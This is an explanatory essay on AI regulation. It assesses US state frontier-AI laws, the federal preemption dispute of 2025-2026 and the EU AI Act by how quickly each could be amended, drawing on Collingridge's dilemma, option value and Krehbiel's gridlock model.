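# Judging AI rules by how easily they can be revised later

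## The AI rules in dispute and who can change them

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States is state law. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and since 2025 Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to override the many laws that states have passed. The European Union has had a comprehensive law, the AI Act, since 2024. Nobody who drafts such rules knows what AI systems will be able to do in three or five years, so some of the rules will probably be mistaken, and others will become outdated as the technology changes.

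One proposed test for choosing among AI rules is amendability, meaning how quickly and reliably lawmakers or officials can change a rule once someone shows that it no longer fits. The test is meant to be neutral between tightening a rule and loosening it. Applying it starts with identifying who has the power to rewrite each rule, which depends on a handful of legal terms.

### The legal terms

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts can interpret a statute or strike it down, but only a legislature can rewrite it. California's SB 53, a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The statute itself sets this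 threshold, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the threshold will be too high until the California Legislature passes another bill.

Legislatures often leave such details to an agency, which issues rules that bind companies much as a statute does. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified" model, and somebody has to decide how much modification is substantial. Under a draft bill that two members of the US House released in June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could set the criteria by rule, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A Secretary who got the criteria wrong could revise them without going back to Congress. However, agencies have only the powers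 that a statute gives them, and this limit has mattered a lot in the federal dispute.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. When Congress preempts expressly, it usually specifies in the statute which types of state law are overridden, and courts decide the borderline cases, as Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* describes. The result can be a federal floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not.

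Deadlines for reporting safety incidents show the difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of 15 days. If that were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If it were a ceiling, New York would lose that deadline, and its legislature could not restore it however strong the evidence that 15 days was too long. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, making this complaint about the June draft, which she said "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

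Two kinds of clause set a date for reconsidering a law. A sunset clause ends the law, or one of its effects, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, the June draft's ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models would lapse after three years. A weaker kind, the review clause, requires someone to re-examine the law by a set date but leaves it in force whatever the reviewer finds. Under SB 53, for instance, the California Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year and may recommend updates. National Law Review infers that the law's scope "will likely evolve over time", which may be optimistic, since the Legislature need not adopt the department's recommendations.

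### The laws on the books in December 2026

By spring 2026, 38 states had adopted nearly 100 AI measures, by Just Security's count. Most concern particular uses of AI. The federal dispute has centred on a much smaller group, which the table lists with the EU's law.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State legislature and governor |
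| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted | State legislature and governor; some details by agency rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; most provisions start 1 January 2027 | State legislature and governor |
| Colorado, 2026 AI law | Signed 14 May 2026, replacing an act of 2024 | State legislature and governor |
| European Union, AI Act | In force since 2024, with duties starting in stages | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission; some details by the Commission alone |

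The California, New York and Illinois statutes all apply to frontier developers and rely mainly on disclosure. In California, a developer with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, essentially the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is similar but adds a power to make rules. Illinois's statute is the first in any state to require developers to hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

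Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so it applied to many companies that train no models. In May 2026, before the act's duties had been enforced, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law centered on notifying the people affected.

In all four states, the legislature and governor have the formal power to amend the law. A judge can block a state law but cannot write a replacement. In the EU, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes an amendment, and both the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must agree to it. They did so in 2026, when they postponed some of the Act's duties.

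The federal government so far has no statute that sets safety duties for frontier developers, though general law still applies to AI, including product liability, negligence and anti-discrimination law. Passing such a statute, or amending it later, would require a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 votes in the Senate for most bills, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

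### The federal dispute, 2025 to 2026

Congress first came close to overriding state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on them into that year's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Its backers shortened it to five years to try to reach a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

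Despite the defeat, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme.

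Agencies were slow to carry out the order. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, though all the deadlines fell on or before 11 March. By late June the Commerce Department still had not published its evaluation of onerous state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was therefore waiting too, because its instructions took effect only after Commerce published. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, did not act until 1 July, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Its theory was that existing federal law displaces a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict.

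The task force did have one early success. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado's 2024 act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court then blocked enforcement. Colorado's legislature rewrote the law before the court had decided the case. Jung doubts that the administration could repeat this across the country, because each lawsuit reaches only one statute and the challengers have to prove that statute unconstitutional.

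Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued since December 2025 that the executive branch cannot preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces his objections to each federal move. His reading fits EPIC's opposition to preemption, but Jung, who regards federal oversight of AI as well founded in policy and constitutional law, also describes Congress as the only branch with the authority for broad preemption.

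The administration seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In a four-page legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave laws of general application alone. Just Security objected that "undue burden" comes from a constitutional doctrine about interstate commerce and has no established meaning in preemption law. Under that doctrine, courts weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits, but the framework mentions no such weighing, so courts would have to decide what the phrase meant. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, whether or not one supports preemption.

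Of the bills that followed, the Great American AI Act drew the most attention. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as joining "growing ranks" of frameworks on Capitol Hill. The draft paired safety duties for frontier developers with the three-year limit on state laws. Its sponsors argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Durability is a reasonable goal for a law, though it is in some tension with ease of revision.

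The draft quickly met opposition. A House commission on AI co-chaired by Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, rejected it as a basis for dialogue, and the AI company Anthropic urged that any doubt about the scope of preemption be resolved in the states' favour. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the bill's preemption clause targets.

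Senators worked on a separate text. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were discussing a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe models and limits on state enforcement. The terms were still under negotiation, and three days later no text was public, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stopped by the end of the month. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

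The election on 3 November changed who will be negotiating. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would stand. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. As of late November no attempt to override state AI laws had become a statute. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on 7 December, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard may now be possible.

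The Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass laws without Republican support. They have fewer than 60 votes in the Senate and less than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override Trump's veto. A federal AI statute passed in the next two years will therefore need support from both parties, and so will any later attempt to fix it, unless the balance of power shifts a great deal.

Every option under consideration has serious critics. Supporters of a national standard object to fifty different regimes, and the states' frontier laws depend on a computing threshold that may become outdated. Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. These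 critics may all be partly right, but some faults would be easier to fix than others. A state legislature could change its own threshold with one bill, while a mistake in a federal ceiling would bind every state until Congress acted or the ceiling expired. If every option is flawed, how much should ease of repair count?

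## Why ease of revision should count, and when it should not

Policy writers call a law flexible, adaptive or future-proof for several reasons, and only some of them concern how easy the law is to change. Judging how much weight ease of revision deserves requires separating those reasons.

### What amendability is

Amendability is how quickly and reliably people can change a rule once someone shows that it no longer fits. It depends on both the rule and the institution that can rewrite it. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would probably be harder to change in an act of Congress than in a Commerce Department regulation, even if the wording were identical.

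An institution that revises rules quickly may not do so reliably. Suppose an agency always takes 18 months to repair an outdated threshold, while a legislature repairs half of its outdated thresholds within four months and never repairs the rest. Comparing only completed repairs would make the legislature look faster. A single score for ease of revision would also hide whether a rule is easier to loosen than to tighten, as when officials can waive a duty in a week but need a new statute to strengthen it.

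The words "once someone shows" exclude change for its own sake. A rule that changes after every election may respond to evidence no better than one that never changes. People will disagree about whether a rule has stopped fitting, especially if its purpose is unclear. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments submitted to that group, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest writing the purpose into the law. For example, a clause might direct the regulator to exclude models that it is confident pose little or no material risk to public safety. Both sides of a later argument could then judge the rule against its stated purpose.

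Correction time starts when the rule stops fitting, which is before the period that amendability measures. Suppose a computing threshold becomes outdated in January, researchers demonstrate the problem in July, and the legislature amends the threshold the following June. The correction time is 17 months, and the legislature took 11 of them. Analysts can estimate these intervals from past amendments, with some difficulty.

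Being easy to amend is different from being vague. A statute that required developers only to act reasonably might go unamended for fifty years because it specifies so little. Someone, usually a court, would still have to decide what was reasonable for a model with new abilities, and a company might wait years for the answer. How fast the rule changes in practice therefore depends on how fast judges revise their reading of the statute, and has little to do with the age of the text. The same question of speed arises for Dickinson and Frazier's case for relying on the common law, the rules that judges develop from one case to the next.

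How easily a rule can be revised also differs from how easily the harm it is meant to prevent can be reversed. A regulator might be able to lower a safety threshold within a week, but that would not bring back anyone killed by a model that fell below the old threshold. Conversely, Congress could lock a clumsy paperwork requirement into law for ten years, although the harm it did would be easy to repair.

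Finally, a government can have the power to change a rule without the capacity to do it well. An agency may be free to revise a definition at any time but employ nobody who can tell that the definition is failing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests frontier models, has the opposite problem. Its staff might be the first to notice that a statutory threshold had stopped working, but only Congress could rewrite it. Capacity helps a government notice mistakes sooner, but it does not remove veto points, which are people, bodies or procedures that can block a change.

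### The argument

The case for counting amendability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers cannot reliably foresee which AI rules will fit a few years from now.
2. A rule that does not fit tends to stay in place, and it does harm for as long as it stays.
3. Legal regimes differ in how quickly they correct such rules.
4. The time a regime takes to correct its mistakes is therefore part of its value.

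In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI illustrate the first premise with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill's cutoff would have been more or less obsolete within months. According to Arnold and Bernardo, the bill's final draft allowed the cutoff to be updated only for inflation. They add that a threshold can also catch large models that turn out to be harmless.

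Winter and Bullock also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a federal law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. People remember failures like this and seldom write about a definition that worked for thirty years. But the examples still support the claim that lawmakers often guess wrong about new technology, and the argument depends only on that claim.

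In support of the second premise, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser observe in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that consensus on regulation is hard to reach and that institutions tend to favour stability over revision. Rules therefore persist even when new evidence counts against them. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. That total was unusually low, but in any year a bill to fix an AI statute would have to compete to be one of the few that pass.

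The third premise is the most open to doubt. Winter and Bullock say that agencies can update definitions "more rapidly and reliably" than legislatures can amend statutes. The procedures make this plausible, since an agency needs no floor vote. But an agency that can revise a rule quickly may not do so, and only the record of actual revisions can show how large the differences are.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of an option

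The idea is older than AI policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his observation that by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air of large cities. Decades later the effect was obvious, but the design was hard to change because so many other things had come to depend on it.

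Collingridge advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, since he thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes a definition under which a decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon eliminate. Amendability applies this idea to rules, but more narrowly. It leaves out how much damage a mistake does while it lasts, so a fair comparison of rules has to add that separately. Rules also become entrenched much as technologies do, because companies build compliance departments around them and auditors come to earn their living from them.

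Croy agrees that corrigibility matters but argues that Collingridge never showed it to be worth what it costs. Watching for errors and keeping alternatives available both take money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have worked out what monitoring it would cost or whether it would be serious enough to justify the expense. Knowing that some mistakes will occur is not enough, since they might be trivial. Croy concludes that choosing corrigible options requires at least some ability to predict.

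This is a good objection to Collingridge's strongest claims, and it also limits the amendability test. But legislators writing AI rules in 2026 are less ignorant than the car makers of 1908 were. They have seen how quickly a threshold can go out of date, and they can roughly estimate the harm an outdated one would do.

Economists have a way of putting a price on the power to revise. It goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model simply. Someone must decide in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, its future benefits are uncertain, and the uncertainty clears up at the start of the second period. Leaving the land alone in the first period keeps both choices open. The option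 value is

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E means the expected, or probability-weighted, value in the second period. In words, it is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts, minus the expected value of the best choice made beforehand. It can never be negative, because a person who learns nothing useful can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

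The same arithmetic applies to rules. Suppose Congress must choose between a strict and a lenient rule for frontier developers. The models are equally likely to be dangerous or manageable, and everyone will know which by the second period. The table gives invented figures for society's benefit in that period.

| Rule in the second period | Models prove dangerous | Models prove manageable | Expected value |
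|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Lenient | 0 | 80 | 40 |

If Congress has to set the second-period rule today, it should choose the strict one, worth 60. If it can revise the rule later, it will keep it strict when the models prove dangerous and relax it when they prove manageable. That raises the expected value to 90, so the power to revise is worth 30.

Slow or unreliable revision is worth less. If Congress starts with the strict rule and attempts to relax it succeed only 40 per cent of the time, the power to revise is worth 12. If relaxing the rule always succeeds but takes up half of the second period, that power is worth 15. It is worth nothing if nobody learns between the periods, which is Fisher's point that an option to postpone has value only to someone who will learn by waiting. If the revisable regime costs more than 30 to run, or deters more than 30 worth of investment,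 Congress should prefer the fixed rule.

The value of keeping options open may be modest in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, describes research on tropical forests in Costa Rica. The researchers found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same could be true of AI rules, in which case getting their substance roughly right would matter more than being able to change it.

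Option value also doesn't determine which rule to begin with. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, uses the concept to argue for waiting. Its comments to the White House science office warn that premature rules impose irreversible costs, and recommend relying on existing law while evidence accumulates. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as the OECD points out about climate change, where damage builds up while governments put off a decision. ICLE also wants Congress to preempt state laws on the design and training of models, a commitment that Congress might itself find hard to undo. ICLE recommends sunset clauses and periodic reviews for future AI regulations, and its reasoning seems to support them for preemption too.

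### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to AI governance as a whole. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if that becomes necessary, a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume there is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with such large implications for national security will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

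The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to devote almost unlimited money and political capital to it. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify a measure's cost many times over. But this argument would support nearly any measure with some chance of helping, and it gives no guidance on which to fund first when skilled staff and legislators' attention are scarce.

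The policies themselves are more restrained, and many are meant to give governments better information. Developers would publish non-sensitive material about their safety practices and report the rest confidentially to a federal agency, and independent auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock note that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They want Congress to protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, since SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risk. They also want agencies and allied governments to share what they learn.

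Other proposals would strengthen the government's own abilities. Congress would give CAISI a statutory basis, more money and a wider mandate to evaluate models. The government would set voluntary standards for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Agencies would hire technical experts faster and pay them more, and might keep a reserve corps of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British level far too low.

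Two recommendations affect how easily lawmakers could revise rules later. The first is to let an agency define terms such as "frontier model", or to write duties that take effect only when a stated condition is met. The EU's AI Act does some of this, but the statute itself applies the rules to models rather than to the companies that make them, which has caused confusion over when a modified model counts as a new one. The second recommendation is to avoid broad preemption until Congress has settled on a federal approach. The argument is that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad preemption law or to follow it soon with substantial AI legislation.

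Winter and Bullock answer libertarians who would leave AI to the market by arguing that a truly transformative AI would have military uses comparable to those of nuclear weapons, which nobody would leave to the market. They reply to those who want strict rules now that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and that restrictions may do more harm than they prevent. They add that sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who favour them should support these measures in the meantime. In a shorter version of the argument published in July, Bullock (2026) presents the strategy as compatible with several rival proposals, including stricter liability for developers and private regulators that the government would license.

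They also take up four objections to the strategy itself:

- Regulators with new powers may use them too eagerly. Winter and Bullock answer that most of the powers they propose are mild, and that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies.
- Flexible rulemaking can bypass elected legislators. They accept the tension, but think an unprepared government would be more likely to resort to undemocratic emergency measures.
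- A more capable government could abuse its capacity. They take this seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and they suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.
- Private governance might be enough. They reply that private regulators would still need a competent public body to license them, and that a voluntary scheme cannot compel a company that defects.

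The first and third replies are somewhat at odds. Winter and Bullock rely on the White House to restrain overeager agencies, but their example of abuse is the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic during a contract dispute, and that department answers to the president. Courts and Congress would therefore have to supervise agencies more than Winter and Bullock suggest.

Radical optionality mostly concerns how to prepare for regulation, while the amendability test is a way of choosing between rules. For example, a strict licensing scheme that an agency could relax within three months would do well on the test, but Winter and Bullock would oppose it as premature. The test also needs weaker assumptions, since a reader who thinks transformative AI is a fantasy can still accept that a threshold written in 2026 may not suit the models of 2029.

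### Rules that people need to rely on

Legal philosophers have long considered stability part of law's value. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists constancy over time among eight requirements of a working legal system, because people cannot guide their conduct by rules that keep changing. Joseph Raz held that laws should be relatively stable so that people can make long-term plans.

In the 1990s, the economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telecommunications regulation in five countries and argued that investors hold back unless something prevents the government from changing the terms at will. A telephone company that has buried its cables cannot take them elsewhere if the government then cuts the prices it may charge. On this view, a regulatory system can be better because it is hard to change. ICLE similarly credits the growth of commercial spaceflight to a stable legal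 regime that Congress created in 2004, though the falling cost of rockets presumably helped too.

Part of the objection is Fuller's worry about frequent change, but a rule can be easy to amend without being amended often. Arnold and Bernardo, who also list unpredictability among the barriers to updating AI rules, suggest reviews at regular intervals, with set procedures and adequate notice. A company that knows the regulator will revisit a threshold every January can plan for it, and is arguably better placed than the companies that prepared for Colorado's short-lived 2024 act.

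Levy and Spiller's argument is harder to answer, but it applies to some AI rules more than others. The state frontier laws mainly require disclosure, and a new reporting form does not destroy the value of a data centre. A power to forbid the release of a finished model might destroy a great deal of value, and investors would reasonably want to know how easily officials could widen that power. Stability should therefore count for more when a rule puts more investment at risk.

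Some rules also work only if people trust them to last. An engineer deciding in 2027 whether to report a danger needs to know that the law will still forbid retaliation in 2029. Much of that protection's value comes from being hard to withdraw, so for such rules durability should outweigh ease of revision.

### Revision as a way to weaken rules

A procedure that lets lawmakers improve a rule also lets them weaken it. In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before the law was fully in force. Civil society groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now, which had worked hard for the Act, warned that reopening it under American pressure could undo its protections. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that changing rules as knowledge improves is a "crucial feature" of regulating anything that keeps changing. They are right in general, but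 the groups had reason to worry, because the amendment that followed postponed some of the Act's duties.

Obstacles to amendment protect whatever text is already in place. If Congress enacted a weak federal ceiling, the Senate's 60-vote threshold would protect it as much as it would a strong one. Drafters who make a rule hard to change assume that they know more than their successors, or are less beholden to the companies they regulate. The first assumption seems doubtful in a field where knowledge is growing quickly.

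It is less clear when ease of revision should not count. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. The companies with the most to gain will therefore take part whenever a rule is open for revision, and the public mostly will not. The article also describes research on fisheries, where political pressure leads officials to resolve scientific doubts in favour of a larger catch. If AI rules follow the same pattern, reopening them often would tend to loosen them whatever the evidence showed.

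Careful drafting can offset some of this. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a statute should specify what data an agency must consider before updating a definition and limit how far an update can go. These constraints bind agencies but not the legislature that wrote them, so they offer little protection when a majority of legislators wants to repeal the rule.

The objection is strongest for rules that restrain the government itself. Suppose a law barred federal agencies from using AI to track political opponents. The officials best placed to loosen it would be the ones it was meant to stop, and they could easily find reasons to call it out of date. Such a rule ought to be hard to change, even if that leaves some drafting errors in place for years.

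### Harm that no amendment can undo

Correcting a problem after the fact works only if the damage is bearable in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the record since Collingridge wrote is better than he feared. Regulators in rich countries let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before acting, but controls later caught up. The article counts this as a success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly while the rules lag behind.

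Some of the harms that frontier laws address, such as mass deaths in a single incident, would not meet that condition. In the two-period example, the power to revise was worth 30. If starting with the lenient rule carried a one-in-ten chance of an irreversible loss of 1,000 in the first period, the expected loss would be 100, and correcting the rule afterwards, however quickly, could not reduce it.

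This argument concerns how strict a rule should be at the start, however, and a strict rule can still be easy to amend. Being easy to amend can also help before any disaster. If testers find that models below California's computing threshold have become dangerous, a regulator able to lower the threshold in weeks might prevent the first incident, while a legislature that needed a year might be too slow. That depends on having a warning, and where none is likely, lawmakers have to require protection beforehand, as they did for reactors and airliners. In those industries, engineers add several layers of safety to keep a single failure from becoming a disaster, and a fairly small number of expert organisations run the systems. Frontier AI also has few developers, but the article lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the risks that societies have found hardest to manage,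 and general-purpose models seem to fit that description.

A power to relax a strict rule quickly can also be dangerous, because officials may use it too soon. When one mistake could be irreversible, lawmakers have good reason to make rules quicker to tighten than to loosen, for instance by requiring stronger evidence before a regulator removes a safeguard. The test would then no longer treat tightening and loosening alike. That seems justified for rules against catastrophic risk, but not for most other rules. For example, if Colorado's legislature drafts a poor notice for job applicants, it can fix the wording the following year.

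## How to estimate how long a correction will take

Analysts have to estimate a new law's correction time from its wording, the people who would need to agree to a change, and what happened to similar laws. The estimate will be rough, but that is usually good enough, because the choice between two rules is more likely to depend on whether a mistake would last two years or twenty than on whether it would last two or three.

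The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the provision most likely to drift, that is, to lose its fit because the technology or its uses have changed while the text has not.
2. List everyone who can change that provision, and every veto point along the way.
3. Find out how long comparable changes took.
4. Estimate the time for tightening and the time for loosening separately.
5. Check who would notice the misfit, and whether they can start a change.
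6. Look for groups that profit from the rule as it stands.

### The provision most likely to drift

Laws tend to go out of date one provision at a time. In California's SB 53, the computing threshold will probably go out of date long before the definition of catastrophic risk, which is measured in deaths and dollars. A single estimate of how long it would take to correct SB 53 would mix the two together.

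Numbers and technical definitions are the obvious parts of a law that may need correcting, but sometimes its whole structure fails. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel gives the example of the EU's AI Act in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). The first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so that a system for medical diagnosis would face stricter duties than one for writing poems. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the model behind it could do both. No reading of the draft could put such a model in a single category, so the EU's legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. They could do this without an amendment because the Act had not yet passed, as it would have two years later.

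After choosing a provision, the analyst lists the people who can rewrite it, mostly by reading the constitution and the statute. The list should also include people with informal power, such as a committee chair who can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote.

How long a correction takes depends on what the people at each veto point want, as well as on the number of veto points. Two chambers that want the same thing are barely more of an obstacle than one, and a single chamber can block everything if its members want sufficiently different things.

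### The gridlock interval

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel used a model of lawmaking to argue that the decisive vote on a bill in Congress is usually the one that ends a filibuster (in which senators block a bill by prolonging debate) or overrides a presidential veto, rather than the one that gives the bill a simple majority. Congress can therefore fail to change a law that most of its members dislike, even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

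In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik presents the model as a game with four moves. The median legislator, whose views are in the middle of the chamber, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the three-fifths needed to end debate, then lets the bill proceed or blocks it. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of the legislators can override a veto.

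To apply this to an AI rule, we can imagine the 100 senators lined up by the deadline they favour for reporting safety incidents, from senator 1, the most lenient, to senator 100, the strictest. The president is also lenient and favours 30 days. All the deadlines here are invented, and the line is not to scale.

```
more lenient                                             stricter
|------------|---------------------|-------------|---------------|
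president    senator 34            median        senator 60
30 days      12 days               7 days        5 days
             (veto pivot)                        (filibuster pivot)
             |<------- gridlock interval ------->|
```

The president would veto a bill to shorten the deadline, so its supporters need 67 votes. The 67 strictest senators are numbers 34 to 100, which makes senator 34 the veto pivot. The president would sign a bill to lengthen the deadline, but its supporters need 60 votes to end debate. The 60 most lenient senators are numbers 1 to 60, which makes senator 60 the filibuster pivot. If the current deadline is anywhere between 5 and 12 days, a range called the gridlock interval, one of these two senators will block any change.

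Suppose the law says 10 days. The median senator wants 7, but senator 34 wants 12 and refuses to go below 10, so nothing passes. If the law says 15 days, senator 34 will accept anything down to 9, which is as close to 12 as 15 is, so the median senator proposes 9 and gets it. If the law says 20 days, senator 34 prefers 7 to 20, so the median senator gets 7. As Magazinnik notes, moderate policies are hard to change, and when policy does change, it often changes a lot.

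The same reasoning shows why drift can go uncorrected. Suppose Congress has just adopted the 9-day deadline, and AI incidents then spread faster, so that every senator wants a deadline two days shorter than before. Senator 34 now wants 10 days. The 9-day deadline is already stricter than that, so she blocks any bill to shorten it. A bill becomes possible only when everyone's preferred deadline has fallen by about four days. Senator 34 then wants 8 days and will accept 7. By that point the median senator wants 3, so the correction comes late and makes only a third of the change the median senator wants. Much of the time it takes to correct a statute may be spent waiting for the problem to get bad enough for a bill to pass.

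*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) uses a formal model and finds that supermajority requirements in Congress and discretion in the agencies can work well together, though Americans complain about each separately. An agency can adjust to a changing world while Congress is stuck. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, also a formal model, concludes that such change in the world upends the classic notion of gridlock. That seems right in at least one respect, since a rule that keeps losing its fit will not stay forever inside the gridlock interval, the range of policies that legislators cannot agree to change.

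The model also gives a rough estimate for the Senate that meets in January 2027. Suppose it has 54 Democrats, and every Democrat wants stricter AI rules than every Republican. To tighten a federal rule over President Trump's veto, the Democrats would need 13 Republicans. To loosen one with his support, the Republicans would need 14 Democrats. On these assumptions, tightening and loosening are about equally hard. But if the president agreed to sign a stricter rule, the Democrats would need only six Republicans.

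Magazinnik notes that Krehbiel's model leaves out parties, interest groups and the majority's control of the agenda, and that it puts all disagreement on a single scale. AI policy has at least two scales, since a senator may want strict safety duties and also want to override state laws. Bargaining across the two can break a deadlock, as the sponsors of the June draft hoped it would. Party leaders can also keep a bill that would have won 60 votes from reaching the floor. The interval is best used to identify whose consent a correction needs. The analyst can then look at what those people have done in the past.

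### Comparable changes, in both directions

The best comparisons are past changes made by the same institution, on a similar subject and of similar importance. Importance matters because small and large changes face different odds. George Tsebelis's *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* describes research by Howell and colleagues on federal legislation. When different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, the number of landmark laws fell by about 30 per cent, but the number of laws of the next rank hardly changed and trivial laws became more common. The history of great reform acts will therefore probably make a small correction, such as a new number in a definition, look harder than it is. Old examples can make a correction look too easy, because filibusters became routine only from the 1970s.

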